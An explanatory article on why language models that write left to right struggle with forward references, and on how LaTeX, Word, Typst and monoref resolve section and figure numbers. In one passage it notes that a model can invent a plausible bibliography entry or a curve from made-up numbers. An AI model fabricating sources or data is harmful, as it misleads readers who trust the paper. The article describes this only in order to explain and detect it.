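# Forward references, figure numbers and citation order in documents written by language models

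## What is a forward reference, and why is it awkward for a language model?

A forward reference is a phrase that points to a later part of the same document, such as "see Section 5". A backward reference points to an earlier part. Technical papers, textbooks and legal codes contain many of both, because few people read them straight through and most want to know where to find a proof, a table or a definition. The reference usually includes a number, which depends on how many sections or figures come before its target. For example, adding a section near the front raises every later section number by one.

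Authors of technical papers mostly leave numbering to software, which fills in the numbers by reading the finished document more than once. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in order from the first word to the last. When it writes an introduction, it may have to write "Section 5" while the document has only one section.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
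|---|---|---|
| Forward reference | A phrase that points to a later part of the same document | "Section 5 gives the proof", in Section 1 |
| Backward reference | A phrase that points to a part that has already appeared | "by the definition in Section 2", in Section 4 |
| Target | The section, figure, table, equation or bibliography entry that a reference points to | The section headed "5 Experiments", for the phrase "see Section 5" |
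| Label | A name that the author gives a target in the source file, and that software later replaces with a number | `\label{figure-1}` beside a figure, which the text calls up with `\ref{figure-1}` |
| Literal number | A reference number typed directly into the text, which no software will update | The characters "Figure 3", typed by hand |
| Dangling reference | A reference whose target does not exist in the document | "see Section 7", in a paper with six sections |
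| Wrong reference | A reference whose target exists but is not the thing the sentence describes | "Section 5 gives the proof", when Section 5 is the conclusion |

In LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and computer science, authors can use the `\label` and `\ref` commands instead of typing the numbers themselves. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded ten computer science graduate students working on five LaTeX papers over four months. Of nearly 62,000 edits, 1.1% had to do with cross-references, and 3.7% moved text or objects to a better place. Moving one figure past another makes every typed reference to either one wrong, but LaTeX updates the references that use labels.

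Dangling references are easier to catch than wrong ones. A short program can compare the section numbers mentioned in the text with the headings that exist. To catch a wrong reference, somebody has to read both the sentence and its target and notice that they don't match.

### One sentence and what it requires

A paper's introduction might contain the sentence "Section 5 reports the experiments, Figure 3 shows the error curve, and the method follows [7]." Each phrase is correct only if several things are true of the finished paper.

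- "Section 5 reports the experiments": the paper has at least five numbered sections, and the experiments are in the fifth. An unnumbered abstract at the front changes nothing, whereas splitting the background section in two pushes the experiments into Section 6. Somebody must also have run the experiments.
- "Figure 3 shows the error curve": exactly two numbered figures come before this one. The third figure plots error, its image file exists, and the curve comes from real measurements.
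- "The method follows [7]": the bibliography has at least seven entries, and the seventh is the work that describes the method. That work exists outside the paper, and the method really does follow it.

Whether a work is seventh in the reference list depends on the publisher's ordering rule. In an alphabetical list, its number depends on every work the paper cites, including those in sections that haven't been written yet. If the list follows the order of first citation, the author only has to count the works already cited in the text. A newly cited work is seventh if six others appear before it.

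### Why the number comes before the section

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. The model takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In the book's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and computes new probabilities. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

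In practice the unit is the token, which is a word or a part of a word. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, and large models generally count punctuation separately, as Jurafsky and Martin note. So "[7]" would typically reach the model as an opening bracket, a digit and a closing bracket, and the "5" in "Section 5" is a draw of its own. In symbols, the model draws token $w_i$ from

$$P(w_i \mid w_1, w_2, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

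A left-to-right language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral all work this way. Some models, such as BERT, predict a word from the text on both sides of it, but people use them to classify text, not to write it.

In the running example, the model has written a title, an abstract, the heading "1 Introduction", a paragraph or two, and the word "Section". The next token has to be a number, but the context contains only one numbered heading. "4", "5" and "6" are all plausible, since papers put their experiments in any of those sections. Suppose the model samples "5". The "5" is added to the context, and the procedure never goes back to change it.

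If the model follows the introduction with Background, Method, Setup and Experiments, the reference to Section 5 is correct. If it writes Related Work, Method, Experiments and Conclusion instead, the experiments are in Section 4 and the reference wrongly points readers to the conclusion. If it stops after four sections, the reference points to a section that doesn't exist. None of these headings existed when the model wrote the "5", so the reference was neither right nor wrong at that point.

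Backward references don't have this problem. A current model's context can hold hundreds of thousands of words or more, so when the model writes "as Section 2 explained", it can refer to the heading of Section 2, though it can still make a mistake.

Human authors face the same difficulty whenever they type a literal number into a first draft, but they can go back and correct it. Le and colleagues contrast left-to-right generation with human writing, which moves back and forth between planning, drafting and revision. A model can copy the "5" from an outline if one is already in the context, though the later text still has to follow the outline. A model that can reopen and edit its file can correct the number afterwards. The difficulty arises when a model writes the document in a single uninterrupted run and cannot revise the "5".

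A model of this type cannot, by construction, look ahead at text it has not yet written. Course notes from Calvin University make this point and add that such models cannot plan the ending before writing the beginning, but the formula above doesn't rule out planning. A model could carry some internal representation of a section it has not yet written, because everything that representation needs could come from the earlier tokens. Only experiments on the model's internal activity can settle whether this happens.

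### Phrases that commit the writer

Linguists were studying this kind of obligation well before language models existed. *Predictive categories in expository text* (Tadros, 1994) uses "prediction" to mean a writer's commitment to do something later in the text, rather than a reader's guess about what comes next. A writer who breaks the commitment damages the text's credibility. Each such structure pairs a predictive member, which must signal the commitment overtly, with a predicted member, which fulfils it. Tadros worked at first from an economics textbook and later added books on law, stylistics and linguistics.

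Many of these signals contain no section number. The clearest is enumeration, as in "there are three reasons for the fall in prices". For Tadros, the signal has three parts: a numeral, a noun such as "reasons", "problems" or "ways" whose content is other stretches of text, and a presentation of the information as new. "The three reasons mentioned above" fails the last condition because it points back, so it doesn't commit the writer to giving a list. The numeral may also be vague ("a number of ways"), in which case the writer must still give a list, but it can be any length. *Signalling nouns in discourse* (Flowerdew, 2003) describes the wider class these nouns belong to, which is abstract nouns whose content the reader has to find elsewhere, inside or outside the clause.

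Tadros's category of advance labelling covers sentences in which the writer names an act and commits to performing it. "This can be illustrated by the following diagram" commits the writer to a diagram. The opening phrase of the running example is similar, since it names the act of reporting experiments and places it later. The other categories cover less obvious commitments. A question in a heading commits the writer to an answer, usually after some preparation. When a writer attributes a claim to other people without taking a side, readers expect the writer to evaluate it. An imaginary case ("suppose there are only two countries") should lead to a general statement. Even recapitulation, which looks back ("we have said that..."), commits the writer to add something new afterwards, unless it closes the paragraph.

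The commitments also differ in how long they stay open. A list has to start immediately after a colon or "as follows". "There are three reasons" allows some delay, and a pointer to a section four headings away may stay open for thousands of words. Tadros recommended that teachers hold students to the number of items they announce. The same test applies to a model. Once "three" is in the context, giving four reasons makes the text inconsistent. A label can't prevent this, because typesetting software numbers sections and figures but doesn't count the reasons in an argument.

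Hyland (2017), in *Metadiscourse*, approached the matter from the reader's side. Metadiscourse is a writer's commentary on the text itself rather than its subject. One category, the endophoric marker, directs the reader to another part of the same document, as in "noted above" or "see Fig". These markers can point forward or backward, with or without numbers. The category overlaps only partly with Tadros's. "As discussed below" is an endophoric marker and also commits the writer to a discussion, while "there are three reasons" commits the writer to giving them but doesn't point to a place in the text.

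"As discussed below" is correct if the discussion appears anywhere later in the document, while "Section 5" is correct only if the right material follows exactly four other numbered sections. A model that knows it will discuss something, but not where, is much less likely to be wrong if it writes "below", though this gives readers of a long document less help in finding the discussion.

Lahodová Vališová (2024), in *Endophoric Signposting*, counted 246 backward markers, 131 forward ones and 320 with no direction, such as a bare "see Figure 1", in 36 research articles by native English speakers in linguistics, literary studies and education. Forward markers were more than twice as frequent per word in 48 master's theses by Czech students writing in English as in the articles. The theses were about three times as long, which may explain part of the gap.

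How often writers point forward or back also depends on habit. In *At the end of this study, see the following discussion*, Hint, Ruskan and colleagues compared linguistics articles in Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, counting pointers to figures and examples separately. Estonian and Lithuanian authors both pointed forward 106 times, but the Estonians pointed back 49 times and the Lithuanians 182 times. Linguistics articles evidently work with either balance, so a writer who finds forward references risky could manage with fewer.

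Many forward references also follow a formula. The introduction of a scientific paper often ends with a roadmap, which points to the sections that follow. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) matched 390 AI-generated papers with human-written ones on similar topics. For each paper, they measured the share of sections, figures, tables and other labelled objects that no other section pointed to. Using this measure alone, they could identify the AI-generated paper in 90.5% of pairs, with ties counting half. They excluded roadmaps because a roadmap isn't evidence that one section draws on the content of another. That seems right, since an author can write "Section 5 reports the experiments" knowing only that papers usually include experiments.

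### What later writing can make true

Some forward references are guesses that the model can make correct by what it writes later. If the introduction points to experiments in Section 5, the model can arrange its headings so that the experiments come fifth. If it has announced three reasons, it can write three. This sometimes makes the text worse, because a writer who has announced three reasons but has only two good ones may add a bad one.

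Other commitments depend on facts outside the document. The model can write a caption for Figure 3 and make sure that two figures come before it, but writing can't produce the measurements behind the error curve. It can also write a seventh bibliography entry with believable authors and a believable title, even if no such paper exists. All three phrases in the running example make both kinds of commitment. Even "Section 5 reports the experiments" requires that the section be in the right place, which the model can arrange, and that somebody ran the experiments, which it can't make true by writing.

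A reference to an invented source is neither dangling nor wrong under the definitions in the table, because the source is listed seventh in the bibliography and its title fits the sentence. Checking only the document will not detect the invention, or a curve drawn from made-up numbers.

The two sorts of commitment therefore need checking at different times. A section number can be checked once the text is complete, since either the number or the section can still be moved. An outside fact is best checked before the model writes the sentence that relies on it, with the figure file, the results or the cited paper already in its context. Otherwise, someone has to compare the sentence with the records afterwards and be willing to delete it. Oh and colleagues built a revision procedure that makes this later comparison. One model edits an AI-generated paper, and another compares each changed paragraph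 with the original manuscript, the experiment outputs and the code. If these don't support the change, the paragraph goes back to its earlier wording. In one of their papers, no other section referred to a table of threshold settings. Because the table and its results already existed, the procedure was able to add a pointer to it in the sentence claiming that the method was robust to the choice of threshold, along with a statement of what the table showed.

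## How does document software number sections, figures and equations?

An author using LaTeX can write the opening sentence of the running example without knowing any of its numbers, because the source file contains labels instead.

```latex
\section{Introduction}
Section~\ref{sec:experiments} reports the experiments, and
Figure~\ref{fig:error} shows the error curve.

% ... Background, Method and Setup, with two figures ...

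\section{Experiments}
\label{sec:experiments}

\begin{figure}
  \includegraphics{error-curve}
  \caption{Error during training}
  \label{fig:error}
\end{figure}
```

The tilde is a space where LaTeX won't break the line. The author can choose almost any name for a label, but the prefixes `sec:` and `fig:` are a convention that makes it harder to give two things the same name by accident. `\ref` prints only the number, so the author has to type the words "Section" and "Figure", and correct them by hand if, for example, a theorem becomes a lemma. The add-on package cleveref can print the word as well.

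### Counters, labels and the .aux file

LaTeX reads the source from top to bottom and keeps a counter for each kind of numbered thing. `\section` adds one to the section counter, `\caption` inside a figure adds one to the figure counter, and the start of a numbered equation adds one to the equation counter. Each of these also changes what can be called the current value, which is the number that the next `\label` will record. Braams, Carlisle and colleagues (2025) set out the mechanism in *ltxref.dtx*, the annotated source code for LaTeX's cross-references. In the example, the counters move like this:

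| LaTeX reads | Section counter | Figure counter | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\section{Experiments}` | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| `\label{sec:experiments}` | 5 | 2 | 5 (recorded) |
| `\begin{figure}` | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| `\caption{Error during training}` | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| `\label{fig:error}` | 5 | 3 | 3 (recorded) |
| `\end{figure}` | 5 | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, the current value goes back to 5 because the value set by the caption lasts only until the figure ends.

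To record a value, `\label` writes a line to an auxiliary file, which has the same name as the source file but ends in `.aux`. After the first pass, the file contains these two lines:

```latex
\newlabel{sec:experiments}{{5}{6}}
\newlabel{fig:error}{{3}{7}}
```

The first number in each line is what `\ref` will print, and the second is the page number. The lines above leave out three fields that LaTeX has also written since June 2023, for a title, a link target and future uses.

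`\ref` takes its number from the `.aux` file that the previous pass left behind, which LaTeX reads before it typesets anything. On the first pass there is no such file. `\ref` then prints two bold question marks and LaTeX adds a warning to its log, so the first pass produces this sentence:

> Section **??** reports the experiments, and Figure **??** shows the error curve.

At the end of every pass, LaTeX reads the `.aux` file it has just written and compares each value with the one it had at the start. The code for this is in *ltmiscen.dtx*, another part of the LaTeX source (Braams, Carlisle and colleagues, 2025). If any value differs, LaTeX prints "Label(s) may have changed. Rerun to get cross-references right". The first pass always triggers this warning in a document with labels, because there were no old values. On the second pass `\ref` retrieves 5 and 3, the sentence prints correctly,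 and the old and new values match.

On the first pass, LaTeX prints "??" for both forward and backward references, because `\label` only writes its number to a file and that pass can't use it. The unofficial LaTeX manual, however, describes the question marks as a quirk of forward references. *Cross references* (Greenwade, Gilmore and colleagues, 2018) advises compiling a second time.

If "??" remains after the second pass, the reference is dangling, which means that it has no matching label. Overleaf's *There were undefined references* lists the causes as a typing error in the `\label`, a typing error in the `\ref`, and a label that the author forgot to write. "Section ??" in a published paper therefore means either that the reference is dangling or that the author compiled the paper only once.

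The "[7]" in the running example works in much the same way. `\cite` looks up a name, and the `.aux` file stores that name's number in a `\bibcite` line. A separate rule determines which work is seventh in the list.

### Inserting a section before Section 5

Suppose the author now adds a section called "Datasets" between Setup and Experiments, which moves the experiments to Section 6, and the conclusion contains a second reference to the experiments, where the author typed "Section 5" by hand. The next table shows both references through four passes.

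| Pass | Number in `.aux` at the start | `\ref` prints | Typed reference | True number | Rerun warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ?? | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | no |
| 3, after the insertion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | no |

The labelled reference is out of date for one pass. During that pass LaTeX prints the old number instead of question marks, so only the warning in the log reveals the problem. The next pass corrects it. The typed reference never changes and now sends readers to the datasets. LaTeX gives no warning about it because it treats the "5" as ordinary text.

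Manuals discourage typed numbers. *r481* (Hefferon, 2015), a revision of the unofficial manual, calls them poor practice because the author must remember to update each one by hand. *Cross-Referencing and Bibliographies*, a College of the Holy Cross guide for thesis writers, also warns that updating them manually "quickly becomes error-prone".

When a new section is inserted, typed references to earlier sections stay correct, but those to later sections are now one too low. If a seven-section paper gains a new fifth section, typed references to Sections 5, 6 and 7 all become wrong. Those section numbers still exist, so a program that only checks whether each referenced section exists would miss the errors.

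Deleting a section can leave typed references pointing to the wrong section or to one that no longer exists. If the author removes Section 3 from a seven-section paper, a typed "Section 5" now points to the old Section 6, and a typed "Section 7" points to nothing.

Labels handle deletion better, but LaTeX can miss a deleted section for one pass. If the author deletes the last section together with its label, LaTeX still reads the old number from the `.aux` file on the next pass and prints it. At the end of that pass, it checks only the labels in the new file, so it gives no warning if nothing else has moved. The second pass prints question marks instead of the old number. An author who deletes a section just before submitting a paper should therefore compile twice, even if the first log shows no warnings.

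### Labels that give the wrong number

A label guarantees only that the printed number matches the value LaTeX recorded under that name. There are two common ways to record the wrong value.

Authors often make a new figure by copying an old one, and it is easy to forget to change the label. If the copy becomes Figure 4, the `.aux` file now holds two values for the same name:

```latex
\newlabel{fig:error}{{3}{7}}
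\newlabel{fig:error}{{4}{8}}
```

If two figures share the label `fig:error`, LaTeX reads their numbers in order and the second replaces the first. If the second is Figure 4, every `\ref{fig:error}` prints 4, including the one in the introduction that was meant to point to the error curve, which is the first figure. LaTeX warns that the label is "multiply defined", but it still produces a complete document with no question marks in place of the numbers.

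A duplicate label can also hide outdated numbers elsewhere in the document. With two values under one name, the comparison at the end of the pass would fail every time, and rerunning would never help. Braams and colleagues therefore suppress the rerun warning for the whole document whenever LaTeX has found a duplicate. As a result, an author who inserts a section into a paper with one duplicate figure label gets no prompt to rerun, even though the section numbers are out of date.

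The other mistake produces no warning. If the author puts `\label{fig:error}` above the `\caption` line, the current value is still the section number, as the third row of the counter table shows. LaTeX records 5, and the introduction reads "Figure 5 shows the error curve". This is a wrong reference if the paper has five figures and a dangling one if it has only three. *LaTeX gets cross-references wrong*, an entry in the TeX FAQ, notes that further runs will not help. LaTeX records the same value each time, so the comparison finds no change. A label placed after the end of the figure fails in the same way.

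*Figure numbers are wrong*, by Weeks, shows a document with two figures, each with its label above its caption. The text calls both of them "Figure 3", probably because both come after the heading of the third section in the source. An error like this can go unnoticed for a long time. If the third figure of a paper happens to be in Section 3, the misplaced label produces the right number until somebody adds a section or a figure.

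Equations are less prone to the problem because LaTeX increases the equation counter at the start of the equation, before it reaches any label inside.

LaTeX cannot check whether the reference matches the meaning of the sentence in any of these cases. If the author moves the experiments to another section but leaves the label where it was, `\ref` keeps printing the current number of the old section.

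### Word's fields

Microsoft Word stores a cross-reference as a field, a piece of code whose most recent result appears on the page as ordinary text. When an author inserts a reference to a heading, Word places a hidden bookmark at the beginning of that heading and gives it a name that starts with `_Ref`. The field refers to the bookmark, much as `\ref` refers to a label.

In Word, the author picks the target of a cross-reference from a list of items already in the document, according to Microsoft's *Create or update a cross-reference*. The heading "Experiments" must therefore exist before the introduction can refer to it. LaTeX lets an author write `\ref{sec:experiments}` before starting that section.

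Word doesn't always refresh these results on its own. Microsoft's *Update fields* tells users to select the whole document with Ctrl+A and press F9, or to turn on an option that updates fields before printing. Until the fields are updated, a reference can keep showing its old number, like the labelled reference in the third pass above, but without a warning in a log. If the target no longer exists, the field shows "Error! Reference source not found", Word's equivalent of the question marks.

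The bookmark can also end up on the wrong heading. Suppose the author adds the "Datasets" section by clicking just before the word "Experiments", pressing Enter and typing the new title on the line above. According to Microsoft's *Cross-reference links do not update to the correct heading number*, the bookmark doesn't move when the heading splits, so it now belongs to the new heading. After an update, the introduction still refers to "Section 5", which is now the section on datasets, just as it would if the author had typed the number by hand. To repair it, the author has to find the bookmark's name in the field code and attach it to the right heading.

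### Typst's repeated layout

Typst, a newer typesetting system, repeats the processing automatically. An author writes `= Experiments <experiments>` for the heading and `@experiments` for the reference, and Typst supplies the word "Section" and the number. Typst's *Context* explains that the compiler first lays out the document with placeholders for any values it hasn't yet computed, then processes it again with the values from the finished layout.

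According to the source code of Typst 0.15, released in 2026, the compiler evaluates the source once and then lays out the resulting content repeatedly. Each layout after the first takes its numbers from the previous one, and the compiler stops when the information it used is still true of the new layout. In the running example, the first layout places the experiments in Section 5, and the second prints the 5, which the compiler then confirms. If the information still doesn't match after five attempts, the compiler stops and prints a warning. Some documents never reach a stable result, usually because their numbers depend on the page layout.

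A Typst user runs one command and gets the final numbers, while a LaTeX user has to notice LaTeX's warning to rerun or use a helper program such as latexmk, which reruns LaTeX as needed. Typst also starts every compilation without a previous layout, so numbers from before the last edit can't carry over as they can in LaTeX's third pass.

Typst is also stricter than LaTeX about duplicate labels. In a question on Typst's user forum, *Label `<B>` occurs multiple times in the document when including #outline*, a user had put a label inside the text of a heading. Adding a table of contents repeated the heading and its label, so compilation stopped with an error when the user's code looked up the label. LaTeX would have used the last value and continued compiling.

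### Holding the pages back

The LaTeX package *monoref* (Mohankumar, 2026), first released in July 2026, avoids the second pass. LaTeX normally writes each page to the output file as soon as the page is complete. *monoref* instead keeps every finished page in memory until the end of the document, fills in the missing numbers, and then writes the pages out.

*The monoref package* (Mohankumar, 2026) describes how monoref reserves space for numbers it doesn't know yet. If a label has already appeared, monoref prints its number at once. For a forward reference, it leaves an empty box wide enough for a number such as "4.2.1", and LaTeX breaks the paragraph into lines around the box. At the end of the document, monoref puts the actual number in the box, shrinks the box to fit, and spreads the leftover space between the other words on that line. The line breaks stay the same, so nothing else on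 the page changes. If the label still hasn't appeared, monoref fills the box with LaTeX's usual "??".

If a number is wider than the box reserved for it, it sticks out of the line, and the author has to reserve more space and compile again. Mohankumar labels the package experimental. It runs only on LuaLaTeX, a version of LaTeX with a built-in programming language, and it replaces several basic commands, so it doesn't work with cleveref and some other common packages. It also keeps the whole document in memory, although in principle LaTeX could output a page whose only gap is a section number as soon as it had read that section's heading.

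### Why streamed text allows neither method

These programs get forward references right in one of two ways. LaTeX and Typst process the document again once the numbers exist, and Word does a smaller version of the same thing when it updates its fields. monoref processes the document once but holds back the output until it has the numbers. In both cases, the software fills in the "5" in the introduction after it has reached the "Experiments" section and before the reader sees the page.

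A chatbot that displays its answer token by token cannot hold back a reference such as "Section 5" until the section numbers are final. It also cannot correct the number in a second pass, because that would mean replacing text that the reader may already have read or copied. The model can add a correction further down ("the experiments are in fact in Section 6"), but the original sentence stays wrong.

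The restriction comes from sending the text immediately, so it also applies to a person dictating a letter over the telephone. It disappears if the model writes a source file that software compiles before anybody reads it. The model can then write `\ref{sec:experiments}` in the introduction without knowing how many sections will come in between. It only has to use that name once later, to label the right section.

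## What does a model learn from finished documents whose references already work?

People rarely write a paper in the order others read it. In the *ScholaWrite* study, Le and colleagues used a browser extension to log every edit by ten graduate students, and annotators labelled each of the 61,504 edits with one of fifteen intentions, such as writing new text or fixing grammar. On a sample of 1,000 edits, two annotators agreed fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

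The table gives the intentions that matter most for references. A session here is an unbroken stretch of work on one intention.

| Intention | Share of all actions | Sessions in the first third of a project | Sessions in the last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new text | 57.4% | 221 | 227 |
| Inserting figures, tables, equations and other objects | 4.6% | 28 | 42 |
| Moving text or objects | 3.7% | 8 | 29 |
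| Creating sections | 2.2% | 13 | 17 |
| Adding citations | 1.7% | 16 | 6 |
| Adding cross-references | 1.1% | 8 | 18 |

Cross-referencing was a small part of the students' work, and they did more of it late, once the figures and tables were in place. The counts are small, and one project accounted for 44% of the actions, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the students were still creating sections in the last third of the period, and were moving material around more than before. A section number typed in the first month could have gone out of date at any point up to submission.

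Other parts of the log show the same back-and-forth. The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. In 57% of their sittings, they switched between three or more intentions.

The log doesn't include any outline that a student made on paper or in another program. In an earlier pilot, described in *Decoding the End-to-end Writing Trajectory in Scholarly Manuscripts*, Koo, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2023) gave four people thirty minutes to describe their research plans. One of them wrote 886 words straight through and deleted only 13. Two annotators disagreed almost completely about whether this person had been planning or already writing final text. Koo and colleagues think the participant was probably following a plan in their head. So people can write left to right, at least for a page or two, and even a complete record of their typing may not show their plan.

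The published paper shows even less of the order in which it was written. A student may add "Section 5 reports the experiments" to the introduction on the last evening, when the experiments have been in Section 5 for weeks. In the finished file, that sentence comes before everything the student looked at to write it. A model trained on the file has to predict the "5" from the title, the abstract and part of the introduction.

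### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the general problem in a forum post in April 2023. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Some text, Yudkowsky pointed out, is much harder to predict than to produce. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes after seeing only the product, a reader would have to factor it. The same goes for a list that gives a hash before the text it came from. (A hash is a short code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't feasibly turn back into the text.)

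Yudkowsky's less exotic examples are more relevant here. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in a laboratory, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. People also spend hours or days writing text that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. "Section 5 reports the experiments" is a mild case, in which the model has to predict a number that the author could look up.

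The replies mostly accepted that prediction can require more than human ability, but disputed what follows from that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared the task to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to do that, so the difficulty of perfect play tells us little about the program's abilities. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, similarly argued that we learn very little about what people can do from the fact that some of them try to predict lottery numbers. A system with limited computation would do better to use it on something other than predicting random details.

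Kulveit's objection applies to section numbers. A model in training can learn how often authors split the background section in two and give "4", "5" and "6" suitable probabilities, but it can't find out whether a particular author did so.

Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, noted in reply to Yudkowsky's post that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If a model learned from records of chess games that name the winner before listing the moves, a user could write that White wins and let the model continue. A model that predicts well enough should then produce moves that lead to a win for White. A commenter called titotal was unconvinced, because the model would still be matching patterns in human games, and the GPT models of the time made illegal moves.

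A forward reference resembles the line that names the winner. In training, the model predicts the "5" that an author chose. When the model writes its own paper, there is no author's choice to predict, and the rest of the text has to match the "5". Yudkowsky's argument is about training. In the model's own paper, the reference works only if the model can write a body that fits it. The illegal moves that titotal describes are equivalent to a body that doesn't fit.

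A reader on the forum LessWrong who later reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text.

### Products without the process

Steve Newman, a software engineer, complained in *Process vs. Product* (2023) that models learn from finished stories and working programs without seeing the editing and debugging that produced them. He thought this would leave models poor at any task that requires a long process before the first word of the answer. GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573 when it had to give the product directly. Schools teach children a procedure for this instead of expecting them to work it out from a list of answers.

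In an example from Newman that is similar to the problem of forward references, a textbook author is halfway through a chapter and notices that the next concept depends on an idea planned for a later chapter. The author then goes back and changes the outline. A program that can only add another word to the end can't do this. Newman also doubted that it would help much to have a model write an outline first and then each chapter separately, since problems with the outline tend to appear only during the writing.

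Newman concluded from this that language models were a side track on the way to human-level AI, and that developers would have to train models on the process of doing complex tasks, perhaps separately for each skill. Newman named three developments that could prove the forecast wrong: a breakthrough that let models learn from few examples, as people do; models that could talk themselves through a long task step by step; and models trained on so many finished examples that they could produce a textbook directly. Newman doubted the second and thought the third unlikely.

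The second is roughly what happened. The follow-up *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* describes how, by August 2025, developers were letting models attempt practice tasks and adjusting the models after each success or failure. The most capable systems are still language models, so calling them a "side track" looks like a mistake. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Robert Wiblin listed growing evidence of acceleration, including the size of the software tasks that models now complete. He also recalled that the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that view two months later. Many of these agents reread and revise their own drafts, the step Newman said was missing.

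Newman's diagnosis has proved more accurate than the forecast, since developers did have to add training on the process. The follow-up also raises a doubt that still applies to long documents. Each practice attempt yields about one bit of information, success or failure, so a month-long project would yield about one bit a month. Splitting the project into pieces gives more frequent feedback, but whoever does one piece usually learns something that should change the others. For example, the writer of Section 4 in a long report may discover that it should be two sections.

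Practice tasks could teach models to avoid dangling references, since a program can count them and score the result, but references that point to the wrong place are much harder to score.

### Why the order of writing doesn't force an error

A model that writes from left to right can still get its references right. This follows from a simple rule of probability, and neither argument rules it out.

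Write $r$ for the reference and $b$ for the body of the paper that follows it. The chain rule states that

$$p(r, b) = p(r)\,p(b \mid r) = p(b)\,p(r \mid b).$$

The left side is the probability of a particular reference and body together. The middle expression describes a writer who chooses the reference first and then writes a body given that reference. The right-hand expression describes a writer who finishes the body and then fills in the reference. Both expressions assign the same probability to every possible paper.

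*Large Language Models* (2026) derives the formula by which a language model generates text by applying the same rule at every token. The rule is an identity, so the formula involves no approximation. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to split up the probability of a text. One could equally well start with the last word or the headings.

Suppose that in papers of a certain kind, the experiments are in Section 4 with probability 0.50, Section 5 with probability 0.35, and Section 6 with probability 0.15. Suppose also that every finished paper refers to its experiments correctly. If human authors write 1,000 such papers and fill in the references last, about 500 introductions will refer to Section 4, 350 to Section 5, and 150 to Section 6.

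Now an ideal model writes 1,000 papers from left to right. When it reaches the word "Section" in the introduction, it draws "4", "5" or "6" with the same three probabilities. In about 350 papers it draws the "5". It then has to draw the body from $p(b \mid r = 5)$, which the chain rule gives as

$$p(b \mid r = 5) = \frac{p(b)\,p(r = 5 \mid b)}{p(r = 5)}.$$

A body either has its experiments in Section 5, so that $p(r = 5 \mid b)$ is 1, or has them elsewhere, so that it is 0. The formula therefore removes all bodies with the experiments in the wrong place and divides the probabilities of the rest by 0.35. Suppose that two outlines put the experiments fifth:

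| Sections after the introduction | Probability before the reference | After the model writes "5" |
|---|---|---|
| All outlines with the experiments in Section 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Background, Method, Setup, Experiments | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Related Work, Background, Method, Experiments | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All outlines with the experiments in Section 6 | 0.15 | 0 |

The reference is correct whichever of the two outlines the model draws. A reader given both piles of 1,000 papers could not tell from the references which pile the model had written. The model had no outline when it wrote the "5", and "5" wasn't the most likely number, but a correct reference requires neither. The "5" only has to be plausible at that point, and the body has to follow it.

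The same example shows what became of the difficulty that Yudkowsky described. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, a quantity called the loss. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Predicting the section number in these papers costs even an ideal model

$$-(0.50 \log_2 0.50 + 0.35 \log_2 0.35 + 0.15 \log_2 0.15) \approx 1.44$$

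bits on average. But once the model has seen the number, the position of the experiments costs it nothing more. If the reference came at the end of the paper, the position would cost 1.44 bits and the reference nothing. The total is the same, and the order only determines where in the text the model pays.

Training also favours models that use forward references to predict later text. In a finished paper, the sentence "Section 5 reports the experiments" is a reliable clue to the fifth heading, so a model that uses it predicts that heading better.

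### Where the errors come from

A real model only estimates the two factors, and either estimate can be poor.

Take the second factor first, the probability of the body given the reference. Suppose that after writing "5", the model puts the experiments in Section 5 only 90% of the time. One paper in ten then has a wrong or dangling reference. If a paper has ten such references and each fails independently of the others, all ten are right in only about 35% of papers. At 99% per reference, the figure rises to 90%. The worst case is a model that ignores its own reference and draws the body from the original probabilities. The number and the body then agree with probability

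$$0.50^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.395.$$

An error in the first factor doesn't break references if the model always writes a body to match the number. If it writes "5" in 60% of papers instead of 35%, too many papers will have their experiments in Section 5, but every reference will still be correct. The error does more harm when the number rules out a reasonable body. If the model writes "Section 12" in a short conference paper, it has to invent several unnecessary sections or break the reference. An outline in the context also makes errors in the first factor more harmful. If the outline puts the experiments in Section 4, the probability of "4" should be 1, and any probability the model gives to "5" is a chance of error.

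Poor estimates can come from the training itself. In training, the model always predicts from text that people wrote, but in use it continues from its own tokens. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this difference when it defines the two procedures. Published papers contain few wrong section numbers because software inserts most section numbers. The model therefore sees many documents whose bodies fit their references, but hardly any examples of what a careful author would do after a bad reference. This training should help as long as the model's own numbers are sensible, but it won't help much after the model has written an implausible one such as "Section 12".

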